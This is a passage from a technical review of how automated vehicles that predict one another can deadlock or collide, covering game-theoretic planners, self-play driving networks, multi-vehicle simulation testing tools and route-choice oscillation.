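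The formula comes from the free energy, which is low when the behaviour that others forecast would serve the vehicle well. If *S* is the vehicle's cost for a trajectory, the free energy is −λ log E[exp(−*S*/λ)], where E is the average over trajectories drawn from the forecast. One can draw the trajectories from the plan instead, if each is weighted by its probability under the forecast divided by its probability under the plan. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so the free energy can't exceed the plan's expected cost plus λ times the divergence. The planner minimises this upper bound.

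At a junction, the penalty can act as a tie-breaker. If a predictor gives car A a 60% chance of going and a 40% chance of yielding, with little in between, a plan that matches "go" has a divergence of about log(1/0.6) = 0.51, and one that matches "yield" has about log(1/0.4) = 0.92. With λ at 2.5, the penalty for going is about one unit lower than the penalty for yielding. If the predictor also gives car B a higher chance of yielding than going, the penalty favours yielding in B's planner. If it gave exactly 50% to each option, the penalty would favour neither.

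The deadlocks disappeared in both traffic scenes at both penalty weights that Chiva Gil and colleagues tried, 2.5 and 5. The average distance travelled at the T-junction rose from 30 metres to 51 metres with the smaller weight and 47 metres with the larger. At the merge, the merging car consistently gave way, as human drivers usually do, although the other order would have worked equally well. The predictor had learned this convention from its training data, and the penalty strengthened it.

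However, the plans changed more between cycles with the penalty than without it. Chiva Gil and colleagues attribute this to forecasts that did not quite follow the road, which pulled the cars off their reference paths. Part of the difference may be that a stuck car's plan changes little.

The robots that swapped places in an open space did not have this problem. Passing on the left and passing on the right were equally good, so following the forecast put them at almost no disadvantage. Chiva Gil and colleagues ran three layouts 50 times each, with a predictor that computes an equilibrium of the game instead of learning from data. The fourfold difference in plan changes reported earlier came from the symmetrical layout. With the largest penalty weight, the average change of plan fell by a factor of nearly five in an asymmetrical layout and three in a double crossing. Each layout produced one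 or two violations of the safety constraints without the penalty and none with it.

Following a forecast does more harm when the forecast is wrong. In another test, a single robot had to reach one of two goals while a simulated observer initially gave a 70% chance to the other one. The observer updated this belief as the robot moved. At weights of 20 and 40, the robot never reached its goal. It followed the observer's expectation so closely that the mistaken belief grew stronger, which further increased the penalty for turning towards the real goal.

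The method assumes that a vehicle can approximate what others expect of it, which often means that they share a predictor. Vehicles from different companies might not share one. If company A's model predicts that A's car will go, and company B's model predicts that B's car will go, the same penalty could make both cars more likely to go. Chiva Gil and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and suggest that manufacturers could develop a shared model as an industry standard. They did not test vehicles with different predictors.

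They did test one simulated vehicle in recorded human traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The other vehicles repeated their recorded movements whatever the simulated vehicle did. The table shows how many of the 30 runs for each setting had a collision.

| Recorded scene | No penalty | Weight 75 | Weight 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First crossing | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Second crossing | 26 | 0 | 7 |
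| Intersection | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Emergency | 16 | 0 | 0 |

According to Chiva Gil and colleagues, the car without the penalty drove unlike the humans in the training data, so the predictor made poor forecasts, such as predicting that another car would yield when it did not. The penalty kept the car's behaviour closer to the training data.

Another possible explanation is that the human driver whom the car replaced presumably got through the recorded scene without a crash, so a plan close to what that driver did would probably avoid the recorded traffic too. Because the recorded traffic could not respond, the test did not measure whether being predictable helps others to coordinate.

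The seven collisions at the largest weight are harder to interpret because the paper does not explain them. In that setting, the car covered 37.5 metres on average, about half the distance it covered without the penalty, and the distance varied widely between runs. The car may have driven so slowly that replayed vehicles ran into it, whereas real drivers might have avoided hitting it.

### Vehicles that follow different equilibria

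Results are less encouraging when the vehicles have no common basis for choosing. Engle and colleagues gave simulated vehicles plans from different Nash equilibria of the same encounter. The vehicles collided in most of the cases tested when they carried out these plans without taking new observations. This is the equilibrium mismatch described earlier, which the vehicles had no opportunity to correct.

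Engle and colleagues expected readers to think such a test was too easy to fail, so they repeated it with replanning. At every step, each vehicle observed the others' positions and computed a new equilibrium, always choosing the one that was best for itself. The vehicles still collided in almost all scenarios, including a merge across a three-lane motorway and an overtaking manoeuvre in the oncoming lane. The exceptions were simple encounters, such as two cars that started far apart on a racetrack, where the selfish equilibria were nearly the same as the shared one.

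This is the most alarming result in the simulation literature discussed here, but also one of the least detailed. The paper reports neither collision rates nor the number of cases tested. The selection rule is also close to the worst possible, because at a crossing it makes both cars choose to go first at every step. A vehicle that sometimes accepted a less favourable equilibrium, or applied a right-of-way rule, would presumably do better.

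The replanning was probably also slow. The planner builds trajectories from movements that last one second, so a vehicle would act on a wrong forecast for a second before correcting it. The simulated cars were 70-centimetre scale models, and one travelling at 4 metres per second would cover nearly six times its own length in that time. Real planners can detect several times per second whether the other car is yielding. But they couldn't use this search to do so, because it often took more than ten seconds to find an equilibrium for three vehicles.

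Engle and colleagues suggest that mismatched equilibria might also explain human crashes in which a driver misjudged another's path or speed. They cite reports that attribute at least 13% of US crashes and 11% of fatal UK crashes to such misjudgements. The comparison is weak because a driver can also make an ordinary prediction error, such as misjudging the speed of a car that isn't reacting to anyone.

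A vehicle can also try to infer which equilibrium the others are following, as in a 2020 method by Peters and colleagues. They compared this method with a robot that stuck to a random equilibrium. The comparison is a milder version of the mismatch test, because the robot replanned every tenth of a second in both cases. Inference helped the robot even more in 100 simulations with five agents than in those with three. This makes sense because more agents create more equilibria, so a random choice is less likely to fit.

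Peters and colleagues reported scores that combine progress, effort and closeness to others, so their results can't be converted into a crash rate. The test was also made easier for the robot, which was given everyone's goals and preferences. The same game solver produced both the simulated humans' behaviour and the robot's plans. With five agents, a planning step took 3.2 seconds on average, far too long for a car that has to act on the result immediately.

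Vehicles that compute equilibria independently can still avoid collisions. *Multi-Vehicle Control in Roundabouts using Decentralized Game-Theoretic Planning* (2022) reports an average of 0.2 collisions per 100 seconds when vehicles planned this way, compared with 4.8 when a single calculation covered all the vehicles and 55.8 when they used an adapted car-following rule. Each average comes from five 100-second simulations, so the vehicles that planned independently had one collision in total.

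The vehicles in this comparison apparently all ran the same method, which would make compatible choices more likely than in Engle and colleagues' test. A roundabout also makes coordination easier, because it replaces one large conflict with a series of small ones between vehicles travelling in roughly the same direction.

### Cautious and aggressive drivers

The level-*k* models described earlier predict that two cautious cars will stall and two aggressive ones will crash. *Game-theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network for Autonomous Vehicle Control* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019) tested this at a four-way crossing, a T-junction and a roundabout, all without traffic lights. Its level-0 car treats all other vehicles as stationary obstacles, so it drives as though everyone will stay out of its way. As in the chicken example, level-1 cars therefore tend to yield and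 level-2 cars tend to go.

Every quarter of a second, each car looked one second ahead and chose one of six actions, such as braking hard or turning left. In examples, three level-1 cars deadlocked at the T-junction, and three level-2 cars crashed at all three junctions. When one level-2 car met two level-1 cars, it went first and all three got through.

Tian and colleagues picked these starting positions to show the failures. They then ran 2,000 episodes with random starting positions for each combination of junction, levels and number of cars. The success rates appear only in a bar chart, but their order is clear. A level-2 car among other level-2 cars did worst. The success rate fell in every combination as more cars took part, and was highest at the roundabout.

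These crashes occur because a level-2 car forecasts that the other will brake, so it often does not foresee a collision. The penalty for a predicted collision is already large. The scoring formula deducts 1,000 points for one, while a car that drives at top speed towards its goal for the one-second horizon scores only about 56 points more than a stationary car. Raising the penalty to 10,000 would probably change little unless the forecast also changed. In the chicken game with random choices, by contrast, a larger crash penalty directly made collisions rarer.

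An obvious improvement is to have the car estimate each neighbour's level and respond to that estimate. Tian and colleagues' adaptive car compares each neighbour's latest action with what a level-1 and a level-2 driver would have done, then updates its estimate. It got through all the three-car examples with level-1 and level-2 neighbours. *Adaptive Game-Theoretic Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicle Control at Roundabouts* (2018) reports that an earlier version succeeded in 934 of 1,000 runs against one other car. The 66 failures include collisions, deadlocks and driving off the road, so the total doesn't show how many runs ended in a collision.

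The adaptive car still had trouble in a larger simulated road network with four junctions. In one case, it stopped at a roundabout for a level-1 car that was also yielding. It eventually determined that it should go, but too late for the run to count as a success. Tian and colleagues suggest that updating its beliefs faster might help.

The simulations also included a simpler car that follows a fixed path and yields to any conflicting vehicle within a set distance. This car once stopped inside a roundabout for a vehicle that was fairly far away. The level-2 car to its left hit it because it had predicted that the simpler car would keep going.

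Surprisingly, yielding distances between 7.5 and 11 metres gave the worst results in all three kinds of traffic (level-1, level-2 and mixed). A car with such a setting neither went first nor yielded reliably, so it clashed with both level-1 and level-2 cars. Distances below about 7.5 metres worked well only among level-1 cars, which almost always gave way. Distances from 11.5 to 13 metres worked well in all three kinds of traffic, while much longer ones led to deadlocks.

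In all these tests, the adaptive car's neighbours had fixed levels. If two adaptive cars met, each would estimate the level of a driver that was changing its behaviour in response. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Driver and Vehicle Interactions for Verification and Validation* (2016) gives slight evidence that such traffic may be harder to handle. In its simulations, a level-2 car among level-1 cars broke safe distances more often than a level-1 car among level-0 cars. One explanation it offers is that the level-1 traffic was much harder to predict.

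Attempts to break a deadlock can also cause a crash. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections* (2019) simulates vehicles that try small exploratory movements when they are stuck. A vehicle may accelerate only if it would not hit any of the others, assuming they stay still. Most of the collisions happened when two vehicles both passed this check and accelerated at the same moment. There were no collisions or deadlocks with two or four vehicles at three-way and four-way junctions, but the success rate fell to 84% with ten vehicles at a five-way junction.

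### Drivers trained against copies of themselves

The planners described so far contain explicit forecasts or models of other drivers. A newer approach leaves these out and trains a neural network by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions in simulation and learns from rewards and penalties. In self-play, copies of the same network drive most or all of the cars. Each copy learns to respond well to the others, so it can end up relying on behaviour they share.

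The risk appears when such a driver meets an unfamiliar one. Zero-shot coordination is the ability to cooperate with an unfamiliar partner without prior joint training or agreement. In 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation reported a simple failure of zero-shot coordination between language models, involving the rules for emergency vehicles. Models tuned to different national rules, one set from the US and the other from India, failed in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for untuned models. The models are now old, and the conflict was built into the test, so the results show that incompatible conventions can cause failures, but not how common such conflicts would be among automated cars.

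Drivers trained with Gigaflow, a self-play system from Apple, covered more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents in which a car collided or left the road, according to *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026). That figure comes from a self-play evaluation, so the cars around each driver were copies that had learned together with it.

Gigaflow varies the copies' rewards, so that some drive more carefully than others, and gives the network these settings as an input. But *SHRED* (2026) points out that Gigaflow's vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians all share the same model of movement and much of the same network. A careful copy and an aggressive one may therefore still have more in common than two cars from different manufacturers. *TerraZero* (2026) says Gigaflow copes well with changed conditions, but notes that it was trained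 only on synthetic maps.

Sisask and colleagues trained similar drivers on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and tested them in the driving simulator CARLA, which has its own scripted traffic. The drivers became blocked in 17% of scenarios. In some, the driver pulled out to pass a vehicle and met an oncoming one, and both braked in time but neither then did anything to resolve the standoff. In others, the driver stopped in a tight turn even though it had enough room, which had nothing to do with other cars' predictions.

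Of the two networks, the one that collided with other vehicles less often still did so 15 times across three sets of routes. Two collisions happened when it failed to yield at a four-way stop, three happened while it was passing another vehicle in the oncoming lane, and five were side-swipes. In the other five, scripted cars hit it from behind or drove into its lane, or the route began with a collision already under way.

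The drivers also developed their own way of handling stop signs. Sisask and colleagues watched 117 violations. In 62% of them, no other vehicle needed the driver to stop. In 24%, the driver stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. The remaining 14% were dangerous. This habit comes partly from the reward, which was deliberately designed without a penalty for driving over stop lines. It may work well among copies of the same driver, but a human who expects a full stop could misread what the car is about to do.

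Self-play does not always produce these failures. On the same three sets of routes, Gigaflow's drivers were never recorded as blocked and scored between 92 and 99 out of 100, although they too drove among CARLA's scripted traffic. However, Gigaflow had trained on CARLA's maps and used a network about ten times larger.

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, tested more directly how planners perform with unfamiliar partners. They selected 1,000 recorded scenes with a lot of interaction, let one planner control a single car, and varied the software that drove the other cars. A planner scores zero in a scene if it causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Otherwise, its score depends on comfort and how well it keeps to its lane. The table shows average scores out of 100.

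| Planner | Self-play traffic | Car-following traffic | Traffic imitating humans | Cautious self-play traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play network | 59.5 | 46.7 | 48.5 | 44.3 |
| Network imitating humans | 33.3 | 27.7 | 36.2 | 21.5 |
| Rule-based planner with forecasts | 29.1 | 24.0 | 30.4 | 16.5 |
| Car-following rule | 20.5 | 15.1 | 15.7 | 12.4 |
| Rule-based planner with self-play backup | 59.4 | 48.5 | 54.1 | 47.6 |

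Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that self-play drivers adapt too closely to their training partners. The better evidence for this comes from traffic that imitates humans, where the self-play network lost 11 points while the human-imitating network and the rule-based planner with forecasts gained slightly. The self-play network also lost 13 points in car-following traffic, but that drop is not good evidence on its own, because every other planner did worse there too.

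Even among vehicles that were not running copies of it, the self-play network scored much higher than the three simpler planners in the table. The drop in its score without copies suggests that tests among copies give overly optimistic results, but not that self-play produces worse drivers than the alternatives. On 1,000 randomly chosen scenes, where interaction mattered less, the rule-based planner with forecasts usually did slightly better than the self-play network.

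Every planner also scored lower in cautious traffic than in aggressive traffic. The scores don't show whether this was due to collisions or to cars that never reached their goals. A plausible explanation is that cautious cars blocked the way, which would make the problem more like a deadlock than a crash.

The combined planner in the last row normally follows simple rules and hands control to the self-play network only when none of its 15 candidate plans is acceptable. It lost about 5 points in human-imitating traffic, half as many as the network alone. *SPACeR* (2025) instead rewards drivers during self-play for behaving as a model of human driving would. It argues that drivers that only maximise their own rewards may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people.

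### Cost functions, sample sizes and missing human drivers

These failure rates cannot be transferred directly to public roads, partly because they depend on the cost function, the formula by which a planner compares its options. A few metres' difference in yielding distance changed Tian and colleagues' results from good to bad. The predictability weights that worked for Chiva Gil and colleagues were 2.5 and 5 in one simulator and 75 in another, because the other costs were on a different scale. Manufacturers choose their own settings, so a test with other settings is weak evidence of how often their cars would clash.

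The samples are often small too. If a system fails in none of 30 independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 9.5%, with 95% confidence. The 9 deadlocks in 30 runs at the T-junction are compatible with a true rate from about 17% to 48%. Samples of this size are enough to show that the predictability penalty had a large effect, but not that it makes deadlocks rare. Researchers would need about 300,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure that occurs once in 100,000 encounters.

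Simulators can produce that many runs, and Gigaflow has already simulated millions of kilometres of driving. But more runs don't help if the starting positions are unrealistic or all the cars are copies of one another. Cramped junctions and simultaneous arrivals help researchers find the causes of failures, but tests that use them probably overstate how often failures happen.

No human drove in any of these experiments. The stand-ins for human drivers were recordings that could not react, networks that imitate recorded traffic, or game solvers. Tian and colleagues compared their simulated drivers with real traffic, but only in two reproduced scenes and in average speeds from 56 recorded situations at one junction. People might resolve some of the standoffs by waving a car through or going first. They might also make things worse, for example by rear-ending an automated car that hesitates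 when they expect it to go.

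## Tests of complete driving software with several automated vehicles

The planners in the previous section were mostly research prototypes. Complete driving software also has to choose a route, obey traffic lights and signs, and combine its forecasts with many other rules. Developers test it in simulators, usually by letting it drive one car among vehicles that follow a script. A few research groups have instead given every simulated car its own copy of the software.

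### What a scripted car cannot do

A scripted car moves along preset points at preset speeds. It can cut in, run a red light or brake without warning, which makes it useful for testing how the software handles sudden danger. However, it doesn't respond to the car under test, so it won't hesitate when that car hesitates, and the two can't deadlock because the scripted car never waits. Some simulators use slightly more responsive traffic, such as cars that keep a set gap, but these still don't react as a second automated car would.

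A script could reproduce any particular movement, including an automated car's swerve out and back. But the tester would have to know it in advance, and the movement depends on what the other car does.

*Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a car controlled by driving software avoids a scripted car in two tests. When the software drives both cars between the same starting and final positions, they collide.

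### DoppelTest

In 2023, Huai, Chen and colleagues introduced the idea of running the same software in every car in *Doppelgänger Test Generation for Revealing Bugs in Autonomous Driving Software*. Their tool, DoppelTest, runs several copies of Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. It sends each car's position, heading and speed to the other copies as if their sensors had detected it. Each copy therefore has perfect data on the other cars, and any collision between them must come from a later stage, such as prediction or planning.

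DoppelTest searches for failures with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the most promising scenarios and randomly combines and changes them. It favours scenarios in which road users come close together, have crossing routes, make many different decisions and break rules. The test map covered a street in Sunnyvale, California, with one junction controlled by traffic lights and one by stop signs.

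DoppelTest found 165 violations in 240 hours. Huai and colleagues discarded 42 in which a simulated pedestrian following a script walked into a slow car that had the right of way. They sorted the other 123 into eight types of fault.

At least 40 of the 123 were ordinary errors by a single vehicle: 33 incomplete stops at stop signs, five red-light violations and two failures to find a route. The other 83 were collisions, but many probably didn't depend on mutual prediction either. In 41, the car reacted too slowly when another road user changed direction, and in 19 it didn't change its plan when something moved slowly into its path. Another 12 happened because the car wrongly predicted another road user's path.

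The remaining 11 collisions involved bad decisions to overtake or to borrow the oncoming lane. One of them is a good example of mutual reaction among three cars:

1. The first car pulls into the oncoming lane to pass a second car, which has stopped.
2. It meets a third car coming the other way and stops on the centre line to give way.
3. The third car now treats the first as a stationary obstacle and starts to drive around it. It finds the second car in its way and also stops on the centre line.
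4. Since the third car has stopped, the first resumes its return to its own lane. It ignores the second car, which is now moving at 10 metres per second, and they collide.

A scripted third car would have driven on or stopped at a preset point, so this sequence would not have developed. Huai and colleagues suggest that cars should check more carefully for traffic in the lane they are returning to. This would fix the last decision in the sequence, but not the earlier ones that left two cars on the centre line.

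They also ran a single Apollo car for 240 hours among obstacles that moved at constant speed and did not react to other road users. This produced 1,109 scenarios with collisions, and the obstacle was solely responsible in every one. In 1,097 of them it drove into the back of the Apollo car, and in the other 12 it broke a traffic rule that Apollo had relied on it to follow. The comparison shows that a test can produce many crashes while revealing very little about the software, although constant-speed obstacles are about the crudest traffic a tester could choose.

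Huai and colleagues argue that a collision between two cars running the same software must reveal a fault in that software, so the tester doesn't have to decide which car was to blame. This approach also suits equilibrium mismatch, where neither car is clearly to blame. However, testing cars that all run the same software can't reveal clashes between software from two companies.

### Searching for different kinds of interaction

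DoppelTest's search rewards violations, so it can find the same fault repeatedly. Cavaleri and colleagues designed their tool, EVITA, to look for varied interactions instead, expecting these to lead to more varied failures.

EVITA counts an interaction when a car replans and another car, a traffic light or a sign is the likely cause. Apollo records the reason for each new plan in its internal messages. FrenetiX, an open-source motion planner that the researchers also tested, computes a new plan at every step even if nothing has changed, so EVITA compares each plan with the previous one. It adds up the distances between the two planned positions at each future moment and treats the plan as new if the total exceeds a threshold.

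The tool then classifies the interaction by how far the end of the plan has moved forwards, backwards or sideways. Its genetic algorithm favours scenarios with many interactions, a mix of interactions unlike earlier ones, and few cars. It changes the cars' starting positions, speeds and destinations, and the timing of traffic lights.

Cavaleri and colleagues tested FrenetiX on five motorway and suburban road layouts with two to eight cars, and Apollo on the Sunnyvale map with two to five. They repeated each experiment ten times and compared EVITA with DoppelTest. They classified collisions by point of impact, relative speed and angle. On Apollo, EVITA found 53 collisions of 14 kinds, while DoppelTest found 30 of four kinds. EVITA also found more cases of cars speeding or disobeying traffic lights and stop signs.

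On FrenetiX, EVITA found more kinds of collision on all five layouts and more collisions in total on four of them. The relative speeds at impact clustered around 10 and 20 km/h in both systems. Cavaleri and colleagues attribute the collisions to failed overtaking.

The theory about variety fits the Apollo results less well. EVITA still found more collisions than DoppelTest there, although the two tools triggered similar numbers of interactions and DoppelTest's were slightly more varied. Something else must have helped EVITA, perhaps its tendency to select scenarios with fewer cars.

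These results compare two multi-vehicle methods, and the only comparison with single-vehicle testing is the earlier two-car example. Rerunning each of the 53 collisions with one car following a script would better show how many depended on the cars reacting to each other. Cavaleri and colleagues do not report doing this. They say their work extends testing to vehicles from different manufacturers, but all the cars in each experiment ran the same software.

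### Wait-for graphs

Collisions are easy to detect in a simulator, but deadlocks are harder because a car may stand still for many reasons. *STCLocker* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the wait-for graph, which computer scientists use for programs that block one another. Each automated car is a point in the graph, and an arrow from car A to car B means that A is waiting for B to move. A deadlock is a cycle, a chain of arrows that leads back to its starting point.

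The tool, also called STCLocker, can't see why a car has stopped, so it infers the arrows from movement. It draws an arrow from A to B if two conditions hold:

- A has stood still for a set time, which was five seconds in the experiments.
- The path that A seemed about to take before it stopped overlaps with B's predicted path in both space and time.

Suppose A is driving straight on and B is turning left across its path. A stops short of the crossing point 10 seconds into the simulation, and B stops at 11 seconds. By 16 seconds, both have stood still for at least five seconds. The tool extrapolates their movement from before they stopped and calculates that both would have reached the crossing point at about 12 seconds, so it draws an arrow from A to B. The same check with the roles reversed gives an arrow from B to A. The two arrows form a cycle, so the tool reports a deadlock.

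If B had completed its turn while A waited, the only arrow would have run from A to B, as in ordinary yielding. A third car stuck behind A would add an arrow pointing to A but would not be part of the cycle. Three cars can also deadlock without any two waiting for each other, if A waits for B, B waits for C and C waits for A.

The testing tool generates the forecasts used in this method, so a cycle indicates that the cars blocked one another, but not that the driving software's predictions caused the blockage. This matters particularly for Roach, one of the two systems tested, which is a neural network that turns scene information directly into driving commands and so may have no explicit forecast to inspect.

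### Steering cars into a deadlock

STCLocker scores each simulated scenario, with lower scores meaning that a deadlock seems closer. Half the score depends on how many times the cars' paths cross. The other half depends on the crossing point with the lowest value of

difference in arrival times + speed of the first car + speed of the second car.

If two cars reach a crossing point one second apart at 3 and 2 metres per second, the value is 6. If they arrive together at 0.5 metres per second each, it is 1. Adding seconds to metres per second makes no physical sense, but it ranks slow, simultaneous arrivals as the most promising.

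The tool then changes the scenario in two ways. It may adjust the timing so that cars arrive together. If A arrives at 12 seconds and B at 8, it starts A two seconds earlier and B two seconds later, so both should arrive at about 10. It may also add a car whose route crosses the others, first removing some cars if there are already too many (the limit was about six). If the new scenario scores better than the one it came from, the tool keeps it as a starting point for further changes.

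Cheng and colleagues tested Roach and OpenCDA, a system whose vehicles can communicate and cooperate, in the CARLA simulator at a four-way intersection, a T-junction, a roundabout and a motorway merge. They ran each search for two hours at each location and repeated it five times. They watched recordings of the reported deadlocks to check whether they were genuine. The table shows the average totals over the four locations.

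| Driving system | Search method | Reported deadlocks | Confirmed by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roach | Random | 7.6 | 5.4 |
| Roach | DoppelTest | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Roach | STCLocker | 65.4 | 46.4 |
| OpenCDA | Random | 38.0 | 21.8 |
| OpenCDA | DoppelTest | 52.6 | 29.2 |
| OpenCDA | STCLocker | 122.8 | 48.2 |

Across both systems, STCLocker reported 188.2 deadlock scenarios, compared with 58.8 for DoppelTest, the better of the two alternatives. The confirmed totals were 94.6 and 34.2, so STCLocker still found more deadlocks, but about half of its reports were not confirmed. Some were false alarms because the tool predicted a car's movement badly or because the cars later moved on.

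Timing affected the number of reported deadlocks more than routes did. Removing the timing adjustments reduced it from 65.4 to 37.4 for Roach and from 122.8 to 99.4 for OpenCDA, while removing the route changes reduced it only to 46.4 and 114.6. This fits the game-theoretic models, in which agreement is hardest when neither car has a head start.

### Communication did not prevent deadlocks

Cheng and colleagues were surprised that OpenCDA produced more deadlocks than Roach, even though OpenCDA's vehicles communicate. They suggest that its cooperation rules don't generalise well, and that the outcome depends heavily on the order in which the vehicles' decisions take effect. In one motorway merge, a car slowed down to join a platoon (a group of cars driving in formation) behind the lead car. The lead car also slowed to avoid the joining car, and both stopped.

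However, the systems barely differ in the confirmed figures, which are 48.2 for OpenCDA and 46.4 for Roach. Cheng and colleagues also didn't run OpenCDA with its communication switched off. The results therefore show that communication did not prevent deadlocks, but not whether it made them more or less common.

Communication worked well in a simpler test from *LAST-V2X* (2026), in which two simulated cars approached a crossing on conflicting timings. When both could communicate, the later car yielded in all ten runs, and about two seconds passed between one car leaving the shared space and the other entering it. Communication brought no benefit when only one car had it. Ten successes at one junction are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%, and the test did not search for situations that would make the cars fail. Still, the contrast with OpenCDA suggests that using messages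 to settle who goes first matters more than simply exchanging them.

### Why the counts are not failure rates

These searches prove that failures exist, but they do not measure how often failures occur in traffic, because the tools deliberately create the conditions for them. A rough calculation from STCLocker's results illustrates how much this can raise the failure rate. At its average of 71 seconds per scenario, STCLocker would have run about 400 scenarios in eight hours, of which roughly 12% ended in a confirmed deadlock with either system. The random search was faster and would have run about 500, of which about 1% ended in a confirmed deadlock with Roach and 4% with OpenCDA.

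Even the figures from the random search are not estimates for real roads. In that search, several automated cars drove arbitrary routes in a small area, whereas real cars often pass through a junction without meeting another automated car. With the five-second threshold, the count also includes standstills that might have ended by themselves a little later, although the manual check should have removed some of these.

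The tested systems are open-source research software, not the software of commercial fleets. Apollo comes closest because its developer, Baidu, also operates robotaxis, but DoppelTest used the public version 7.0. The tests also gave each car perfect information about the other cars' positions, which is unrealistic. Sensor errors could cause more failures, but could also break some deadlocks by making two identical cars behave slightly differently.

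### The case for testing one vehicle at a time

*Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2024) argues that multi-vehicle tests are unnecessary in principle, because traffic rules give each vehicle a space it may use, and the whole system is safe if every vehicle drives safely within its own space. Each vehicle can assume that the others will obey the rules, so influence runs in only one direction. It is then enough to test one vehicle in each type of situation: on an open road, when merging and at a crossing.

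This approach does find serious faults. Li and colleagues focused on the moment when a car switches from driving cautiously to crossing. They found accidents, software failures and rule violations in Apollo, Autoware (another open-source driving system) and the autopilots of two simulators. Many of the faults that DoppelTest found, such as the incomplete stops, would presumably also appear in single-vehicle tests.

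As an argument against multi-vehicle testing, though, it has two gaps. First, it covers only safety, and two cars that wait for each other forever are safe. Li and colleagues treat excessive caution as a minor defect, but it may be serious for a passenger or when it blocks an ambulance. Second, it assumes that the rules clearly assign every piece of road and that the software follows them. In DoppelTest's three-car collision, two cars had left their lanes to get around an obstacle, and neither got back before the situation changed.

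### Insisting on the right of way

A vehicle can also follow the rules too rigidly. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) distinguish how a vehicle responds to danger from whether its own behaviour creates danger. Their example of creating danger is a car that brakes so hard that the car behind hits it. They developed a test at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility, in which one automated car drives among simulated humans who react to it.

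*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of this test on Autoware.Universe, the latest version of Autoware. When the car was in a roundabout and had the right of way, it responded to aggressive merging drivers only once they had entered its path, which led to several crashes. In a separate set of 74 cases with a vehicle merging into the roundabout, Autoware crashed in 46%. Liu and colleagues classified its approach as aggressive in nearly all the others.

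Unlike the searches, the Mcity test estimates a crash rate. It makes dangerous manoeuvres more common than in normal traffic and then corrects for this. For example, if a manoeuvre occurs once in 10,000 opportunities on real roads and once in ten in the test, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. After about 3,500 laps of the course, Liu and colleagues estimated one crash per 330 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for average human drivers. The estimate covers all kinds of crash with simulated human traffic, not crashes between automated cars.

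Another fault was an ordinary prediction error. The prediction model did not account for traffic lights, so Autoware predicted that a car facing a red light would drive on. The vehicle running Autoware stopped to let that car pass and blocked the intersection.

Insisting on the right of way can work if merging cars wait. Autoware seems to do both. When merging, it was conservative or very conservative in 78% of cases. Two Autoware cars might therefore get through a roundabout without trouble, so a test using only copies of Autoware might miss the problem. A car from another company would be more dangerous if it merged because it predicted that the circulating car would slow down.

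## Models and simulations of route choice

Automated vehicles also have to predict each other when they choose a route. As in the earlier side-street example, a correct forecast can become wrong because too many cars act on it. This causes congestion rather than a crash, and the problem may take days to become obvious. Human drivers with navigation apps already face it. Varga expects it to be more serious with automated vehicles, because they will consistently act on detailed traffic data, whereas people often follow habits or lack information.

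### Two routes and one forecast

Suppose two routes connect a suburb to a city centre. The travel time on each rises linearly with its share of all traffic, from 10 minutes when the route is empty to 30 minutes when it carries everyone. Automated cars that follow the same forecast make up 30% of the traffic. The other drivers ignore the forecast and split evenly, so each route carries 35% of the traffic before the automated cars choose.

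If the forecast favours route A, all the followers take it. Route A then carries 65% of the traffic and takes 23 minutes, while route B takes 17. The forecasting service recommends B the next day because it was faster. All the followers switch, so B takes 23 minutes and A takes 17. The forecast flips every day, and the followers always spend 23 minutes. The drivers who ignore it average 20 minutes, because half of them are on the fast route.

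More accurate measurements wouldn't help, since the service already has exact travel times for both routes. Any forecast that favours one route will make that route slower. The only forecast that stays correct after everyone has acted on it is 20 minutes on both routes. It comes true only if half the followers take each route, but it gives them no reason to prefer either. If their software breaks ties by choosing the first route on the list, they will all take A, and it will take 23 minutes again.

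The followers therefore need some way to split between the two routes. Flipping coins works much better here than at a narrow crossing, because small imbalances do little harm. If 300 of 1,000 cars are followers and each flips a coin, travel times on the two routes will usually differ by less than 45 seconds.

The delay grows quickly as more vehicles follow the forecast. If a share s of the traffic follows it, travel times on the routes differ by 20 × s minutes, and the average trip takes 10 × s² minutes longer than with an even split. The average delay is 6 seconds when 10% follow the forecast, 54 seconds when 30% do, and 10 minutes when everyone does.

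Slower reactions also help. Suppose all the followers start on A, and each day only a tenth of those on the slower route switch. They reach a nearly even split after about a week. They then keep overshooting slightly, but the routes' travel times differ by only about 20 seconds.

### Wardrop equilibrium and the Braess paradox

The even split is a Wardrop equilibrium, a state in which all the routes in use take the same time and no unused route is faster (Yi and Wei, 2026, *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents*). A Wardrop equilibrium is essentially a Nash equilibrium with so many drivers that each has a negligible effect on traffic.

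The even split also minimises total travel time. Many equilibria don't, because drivers consider their own delay but not the delay they cause others. The price of anarchy measures this inefficiency as the total travel time in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total. According to *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017), this ratio can't exceed 4/3 if travel times rise linearly with traffic, but can be much higher if they rise more steeply. The paper also cites an upper estimate of 1.11 to 1.22 for Singapore.

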